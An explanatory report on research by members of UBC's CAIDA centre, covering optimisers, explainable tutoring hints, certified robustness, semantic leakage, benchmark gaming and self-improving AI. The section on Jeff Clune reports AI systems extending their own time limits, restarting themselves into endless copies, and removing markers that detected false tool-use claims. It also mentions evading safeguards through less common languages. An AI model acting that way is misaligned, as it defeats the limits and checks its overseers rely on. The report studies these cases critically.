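A better explanation for Adam's advantage over SGD on text is that most words are rare. SGD learns slowly about rare words because they contribute little to the average gradient, while Adam makes similar progress on common and rare ones. On standard image benchmarks, where labels are more evenly spread, Adam usually has no advantage. When the researchers made image datasets with many rare labels, Adam outperformed SGD on those too, which is good evidence that the distribution of labels matters, not just the difference between text and images. Kunstner's thesis on why successful training methods work won a national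 prize (UBC Computer Science, *Frederik Kunstner wins dissertation award*, 2025).

The account is still incomplete. Much of Adam's behaviour resembles that of a simpler method that uses only the sign of each component of the gradient. That method depends on the choice of coordinates and performs poorly when the problem is rotated. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, seems to fix this. Schmidt comments in the tutorial, "No idea why!" The usual schedules for lowering the step size also need tuning by trial and error before they work well.

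Leonid Sigal researches computer vision. CAIDA lists visual understanding and reasoning among Sigal's interests, which broadly means getting a system to identify both the objects in an image and what is happening in it. Sigal won a Killam Accelerator Research Fellowship in 2021.

### How a tutoring system chooses a hint

Cristina Conati studies what happens when an AI system explains its behaviour to the person using it. The main test case is a program that teaches university students an algorithm called AC-3, which solves puzzles by ruling out values that can't satisfy the constraints. For instance, if A and B can each be 1, 2 or 3 and A must be less than B, AC-3 removes 3 from A's options and 1 from B's. Students can apply the algorithm one step at a time, pick which constraint to check, or let the program run the algorithm for them.

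*Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program identifies students who need help (XAI is short for explainable AI). The method began with records of 110 earlier students who had used a version without hints. A clustering algorithm sorted them into two groups that behaved differently and learned different amounts. Another algorithm then extracted rules describing behaviour typical of each group, four for the higher learners and fifteen for the lower. Higher learners typically paused to think after choosing a constraint, while lower learners frequently reset the puzzle. Each rule is weighted by how well it distinguishes the groups.

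After each action by a new student, the program calculates a score for each group by adding up the weights of the rules the student's behaviour matches and dividing by the total weight of that group's rules. In one example, the student scores 0 out of 376 on the higher-learning rules and 432 out of 1,383, or about 0.31, on the lower-learning rules. The program therefore predicts low learning and looks for a hint. In an earlier evaluation, this method put 84% of students in the correct group.

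Several hints may apply at once, so the program ranks them by the weights of the rules behind them. For this student, the hints are to use the reset button less (scored 98), rely less on automatic solving (87) and spend more time after each small step (18). The student sees only the first. If the behaviour hasn't changed after 40 more actions, the program can repeat the hint with stronger guidance, such as highlighting part of the screen.

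The hints seem to work. In a study with 19 students in each group, those who received hints learned the algorithm better than those whose version had none, and they followed about 73% of the hints.

### Did explaining the hints help?

Conati's group first asked nine students what they would want explained. The most common request was for why the program had given a hint, followed by how it had chosen that hint. The group then added a button that opens three pages of reasons, including why the program predicts that the student will learn little. Three more pages show the calculations with the student's own numbers. The explanations leave out how the clustering and rule-finding algorithms work, because the designers thought that would be too much to take in.

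This is close to the mixed-initiative tutoring that CAIDA recommends, but most of the communication goes from the program to the student. Students can ignore a hint or say they would have liked to know more, but the explanation pages don't let them correct the program's assessment.

The main experiment, in a paper that the Artificial Intelligence Journal accepted in 2021, tested these explanations on 72 people. One group could open the explanations, and a control group had only the hints. The program did not tailor the explanations to personality or ability, and the experiment was partly meant to find out whether doing so would be worthwhile. Participants took tests of personality and cognitive ability, read a textbook chapter, sat a test on it, worked through three puzzles with the program and sat a second test. They also rated the hints on a five-point scale, and an eye tracker recorded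 how long they looked at the explanations.

The program judged that 25 people needed no hints, which left 30 with access to explanations and 17 without. Conati and colleagues also excluded six of the 30 who never opened an explanation, so they compared 24 people with 17.

| Measure | With explanations | Without | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of possible improvement between tests | 49% | 45% | No significant difference |
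| Would want the hints again | Higher | Lower | Significant |
| Found the hints helpful | Higher | Lower | Significant |
| Trusted the program to give suitable hints | Higher | Lower | Significant |
| Six other ratings, including confusion and understanding | – | – | No significant difference |

The explanations thus improved opinions of the hints but did not measurably improve learning. The groups were so small that an effect on learning would probably have gone undetected unless it was very large, around 0.9 standard deviations or more.

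The gains in trust and helpfulness are also less certain than they look. The analysis left out the six people who never opened an explanation, some of whom said they didn't need the hint or hadn't found it useful. This removed sceptics from the explanation group but kept any similar people in the other group. That alone could have raised the explanation group's average ratings, although the differences were fairly large and probably not entirely due to this.

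Students who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait called need for cognition) spent longer on the explanations. When explanations were available, good readers found the hints less confusing and weaker readers found them more confusing, which makes sense given how much text there was. Less conscientious students tended to learn more with explanations, and more conscientious students less. This last result is fragile because the researchers tested eleven traits for an effect on learning and found only this one, at p = 0.035. If no trait mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 43% chance of at least one result below the usual threshold of 0.05.

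The group followed up on these leads and redesigned the explanations for students low in both need for cognition and conscientiousness. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) compared the new version with the original in a controlled study. With the new version, these students used the explanations more, felt they understood the hints better and learned significantly more. This is the project's best evidence that explanations can improve learning as well as opinions, but it applies to one kind of student, and the study compared the new explanations with generic ones rather than with none.

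## Research and public advice on responsible and safe AI

CAIDA wants AI systems to provide explanations like the ones Conati's group tested, and to be auditable, certifiably fair and provably safe. It describes no process of its own for checking these properties, so members' laboratories do the technical work.

The centre itself mostly contributes talks. None of the ten events CAIDA listed for February to June 2024 belongs to its AI and ethics series, as in the 2025 calendar, but some cover related subjects. On 26 February 2024, Lily Weng of UC San Diego spoke about making deep learning interpretable. CAIDA and UBC's TrustML research cluster held a joint workshop on 28 February, and Pascal Poupart of the University of Waterloo discussed reinforcement learning that avoids risk and respects constraints on 29 February. The timing was probably due in part to AAAI, a major AI conference that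 had just brought many researchers to Vancouver. In April, the Department of Statistics hosted Sherri Rose of Stanford for a talk titled "Ethical AI is More than Loss Functions".

As of 5 December 2026, CAIDA's statement of focus, events pages and membership list mentioned no programme on catastrophic risk or on alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to do what people intend. Several members list safety among their interests, but mostly in an engineering sense, such as verifying that a robot's controls are correct. Members could work on alignment without listing it.

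### How noise can produce a guarantee

Mathias Lécuyer's research on certified robustness comes closest to the provable safety that CAIDA wants. An attacker can often get a completely different answer from an image classifier by changing the image slightly. In a classic example, a small sticker on a stop sign makes a self-driving car read it as a yield sign. Researchers broke most of the early defences soon after they appeared. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the answer.

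*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) describes such a defence, built at Columbia University before Lécuyer came to UBC. Differential privacy protects people whose records are in a database by adding enough randomness to a computation that changing one record barely affects the odds of any result. The defence treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records.

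A number ε sets the strength of the protection. (A second parameter, δ, allows for small exceptions, and is zero here.) If A is the randomised computation, and x and x′ are two inputs that differ by no more than the permitted amount, then for any set of outcomes S

P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(x′) ∈ S)

The classifier runs many times, with fresh noise each time, and averages the scores it gives each label. Because of the inequality, a permitted change can divide the top label's average score by at most e^ε and multiply the runner-up's by at most e^ε. The top label therefore stays on top if

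top score > e^(2ε) × runner-up's score

A finite number of runs can only estimate the averages, so the test uses a lower bound for the top score and an upper bound for the runner-up's. Suppose these are 0.7 and 0.3. With ε = 0.2, e^(2ε) is about 1.49, and 1.49 × 0.3 = 0.45, which is below 0.7, so the prediction passes. In the worst case, the top score falls to 0.57 and the runner-up's rises to 0.37. With ε = 0.5, e^(2ε) is about 2.72, and 2.72 × 0.3 = 0.82, which is above 0.7, so the prediction fails. The cut-off is at about ε = 0.42.

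Failing the test doesn't mean that an attack exists. In this example, no attack is possible even at ε = 0.5, because all the other labels together have at most 0.3 and a permitted change can raise that total to at most 0.495, which leaves the top label with more than half. The simple test doesn't establish this because it bounds the two scores separately.

More noise protects against larger changes but makes the image harder to classify. The method is attractive because it works with almost any network. Lecuyer and colleagues applied it to Google's Inception network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, whereas earlier certified defences had worked only on small networks.

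### Taking a second look at the image

Later researchers found a tighter formula for noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a method known as randomised smoothing. If the noisy classifier picks the top label with probability at least p₁ and any other label with probability at most p₂, its answer is safe against any change of total size

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For 0.7 and 0.3 the positions are 0.524 and −0.524, so r = 0.524σ.

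The guarantee is much weaker against an attacker who can alter every pixel a little. When a change is spread evenly over d pixel values, the guarantee covers only r/√d in each. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so with σ = 0.5 the limit is about 0.0047 per value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). For a 96 × 96 image, the limit is only 0.0016.

In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024), Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues tried to get around this by ignoring the irrelevant parts of the image. The team consisted of Lécuyer, three other UBC researchers and Evan Shelhamer, who was then at Google DeepMind and is now a CAIDA member in computer science. Their system first makes a noisy copy of the image, which a small network uses to produce a mask that gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. The system then multiplies the original image by the mask, adds new noise, combines the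 two noisy images and classifies the result.

Letting the second look depend on the first could have weakened the guarantee. Differential privacy is useful here because it has exact rules for adding up the effects of successive steps. If the looks have noise levels σ₁ and σ₂, together they give the same guarantee as a single look with noise σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

The researchers set both to √2σ, which satisfies this equation. The gain comes from the mask, which removes pixels an attacker could otherwise influence in the second look, so that look needs less noise. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels, the second look's noise halves, to 0.71σ. Combining the two looks lowers the noise on the remaining pixels to about 0.63σ without weakening the guarantee.

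| Test | σ | Measure | Ordinary smoothing | Adaptive smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small images (CIFAR-10) | 1.0 | Accuracy | 48.0% | 49.3% |
| The same images on 96 × 96 backgrounds | 1.0 | Accuracy | 33.8% | 56.3% |
| Faces: is the mouth slightly open? | 0.5 | Accuracy guaranteed for changes up to 0.004 | 45.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | Accuracy guaranteed for changes up to 0.001 | 48.9% | 50.5% |

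The large gains came on tasks that Lyu and colleagues designed so that most of the image was irrelevant. On ordinary ImageNet photographs the improvement was small, and the method increased the computing time for each small image from 12 to 26 seconds.

The guarantees also cover only tiny changes to an image. Standard image files store brightness in 255 steps of about 0.004, so a change of 0.001 is a quarter of the smallest change such a file can record. At 0.005, a little more than one step, adaptive smoothing with σ = 1.0 guaranteed a correct answer on 23.1% of ImageNet images, compared with 21.7% for ordinary smoothing. This is useful progress on a hard problem, but still far from a classifier that attackers can't fool.

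Even a strong certificate covers only changes up to a certain size, and seeing a sign from another angle can alter far more of the image than that. It guarantees that the classifier's answer won't change within that range, but a wrong answer can also be certified. Masking doesn't help when the limit is on the total change to the image, because the attacker can put all of that change into the pixels that the mask keeps. None of this mathematics shows whether an AI agent has acceptable goals.

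### Irrelevant words and language models

Brightening one pixel slightly barely changes an image, but text has no obvious equivalent, and one irrelevant word can noticeably change what a language model writes. Hila Gonen, who joined UBC in August 2025, studies this kind of behaviour, along with bias and how well models work for speakers of different languages.

In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024), Gonen, Blevins and colleagues at the University of Washington named the effect semantic leakage. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to complete a sentence about the job of a man who likes yellow, it wrote that he was a school bus driver. For a man who likes koalas, it gave eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food.

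To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 109 test prompts containing an irrelevant idea, such as koalas, and paired each with a control prompt that left it out. They checked which of the two responses was closer in meaning to the idea. Without leakage, the response to the test prompt should be closer about half the time. All 13 models scored well above 50%, and GPT-4o scored 76.9% on one measure of similarity. If the comparison is a coin toss whenever nothing leaks, a score of 76.9% corresponds to leakage in about 54% of cases. Other measures gave GPT-4o scores of 70.4% and 85.0%, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its existence.

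Llama models trained to follow instructions generally leaked more than the versions without that training. This is a little worrying, since people mostly use the trained versions. But *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) points out that the measure also counts some reasonable references back to the prompt, and that leakage can make writing richer. Leakage matters more when the idea is confidential. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) extends the test to models told to hide a piece of information while writing about something else, and measures how well a second model can detect it.

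Gonen has also worked on a more direct safety tool, OmniGuard, which the publication list *Hila Gonen* dates to 2025. People can sometimes get around safeguards by asking in a less common language, so OmniGuard detects harmful requests using patterns in a model's internal activity that are similar across languages. It was 11.57% more accurate than the best competing detector in multilingual tests. It was also about 120 times faster than the next fastest because it reuses calculations the model already makes.

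### A simulated market for AI tests

Serena Wang studies what happens once companies start competing on a test. A common remedy for gaming the test is to keep its questions private. Wang and three researchers at Stanford simulated the consequences in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026).

The simulation has six AI companies, 51 groups of consumers, four types of funder, an evaluator, a regulator and the media. Each company's model has an ability level in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. A benchmark gives each ability a weight, and consumers have weights of their own. Companies never see a benchmark's exact weights, but they can learn about those weights from their scores and invest accordingly. Language models make the strategic decisions in some runs, while in others the decisions follow fixed rules.

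Dave and colleagues then compared benchmark scores with the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs best matched each benchmark. Keeping the benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Privacy can widen the gap because the hidden questions may reward different abilities from the public ones. In a simplified example, a model scores 0.9 for coding and 0.5 for communication, and its users care equally about both. A benchmark with equal weights gives it 0.7, which matches its value to users. If the private version puts 80% of the weight on coding, the score rises to 0.82, but the users are no better off.

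The simulation is a useful warning to anyone who thinks secrecy alone makes a test valid, but it doesn't measure the real market. The researchers chose the abilities and consumer needs themselves, and on average gave coding and reasoning more weight in the benchmarks than consumers do, so some gap was built in. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, which seems right.

### Jeff Clune and self-improving AI

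The sharpest disagreement about safety involves the work of Jeff Clune, who studies how to build systems that keep inventing new things instead of stopping at a fixed goal, a field called open-endedness. In 2024, Clune and colleagues at Sakana AI in Tokyo and elsewhere released The AI Scientist, which used language models to propose machine-learning research, run the experiments, write papers and review them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, released in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests the new versions and keeps an archive of them to build on. Its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, rose from 20% to 50%. Sakana AI has since opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

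Clune and 24 others also published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal Science in 2024. The paper warned of extreme risks, including an irreversible loss of human control, and urged large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

By May 2026 Clune had co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a startup trying to develop self-improving AI. Hemmadi reported that its first funding round valued it at US$4 billion. The company is not a CAIDA project. It is also common in the industry to warn about a technology while building it. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as doing this with self-improving AI.

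The case that this research can be safe rests partly on how Clune and colleagues ran it. They kept the Darwin Gödel Machine in an isolated environment with time limits, and its archive lets people trace each change back through earlier versions. They also suggested that self-improvement could be used to make systems safer and easier to understand and control, as well as more capable.

The same experiments provide the best evidence against relying on such safeguards. When The AI Scientist's experiments ran too long, it sometimes tried to extend the time limit instead of making them faster. In one run it edited its code to restart itself, which set off an endless chain of copies. Clune and colleagues also tried using the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agent from falsely claiming to have used its tools. One version got a good score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect these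 false claims.

None of this did any harm, and the researchers deserve credit for publishing it. But in each case the system changed a limit or check that people had set, and a more capable system would presumably be better at this. Recording every change also helps only if people can review the changes as fast as the system makes them. Some critics object to removing people from the process at all. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) quotes a physics professor who calls full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity", though the remark is about the industry in general, not Clune.

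### Advice to government and the public

Kevin Leyton-Brown is co-chair and core expert of the AI Insights for Policymakers Program. According to his home page, the program advises Canadian policymakers through office hours, roundtables and policy red-teaming, in which experts look for weaknesses in a proposed policy. He holds the role personally, though directing CAIDA may have helped him get it.

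UBC also suggests CAIDA members to journalists as expert sources. When the federal government released its national AI strategy on 4 June 2026, UBC News' *UBC experts on the federal government's AI strategy* (2026) listed three people from CAIDA with expertise in AI safety: Alan Mackworth, the founding director; Muhammad Abdul-Mageed, who works on language models and their evaluation; and Vered Shwartz, who studies language and common sense. It listed Leyton-Brown for education, adoption and the economy.

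UBC News published a second list, *UBC experts on AI safety and regulation* (2026), on 11 September, in response to a former Anthropic employee's claim that AI developers believe their models could threaten all human lives by the end of the decade. The list names five experts, including Leyton-Brown and Shwartz, but doesn't give safety or catastrophic risk as a topic for any of them. The closest topics are ethics, law and regulation. Neither notice quotes anyone's opinions, so they are evidence of what members can discuss, not of how worried they are.

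UBC AI Safety, a student group, hosts an AI policy reading group for students and faculty. At one undated session, *Shaping & Diffusing AI Norms*, 11 people discussed how AI safety frameworks spread between universities, schools and government, and whose views they leave out. The announcement doesn't mention CAIDA.
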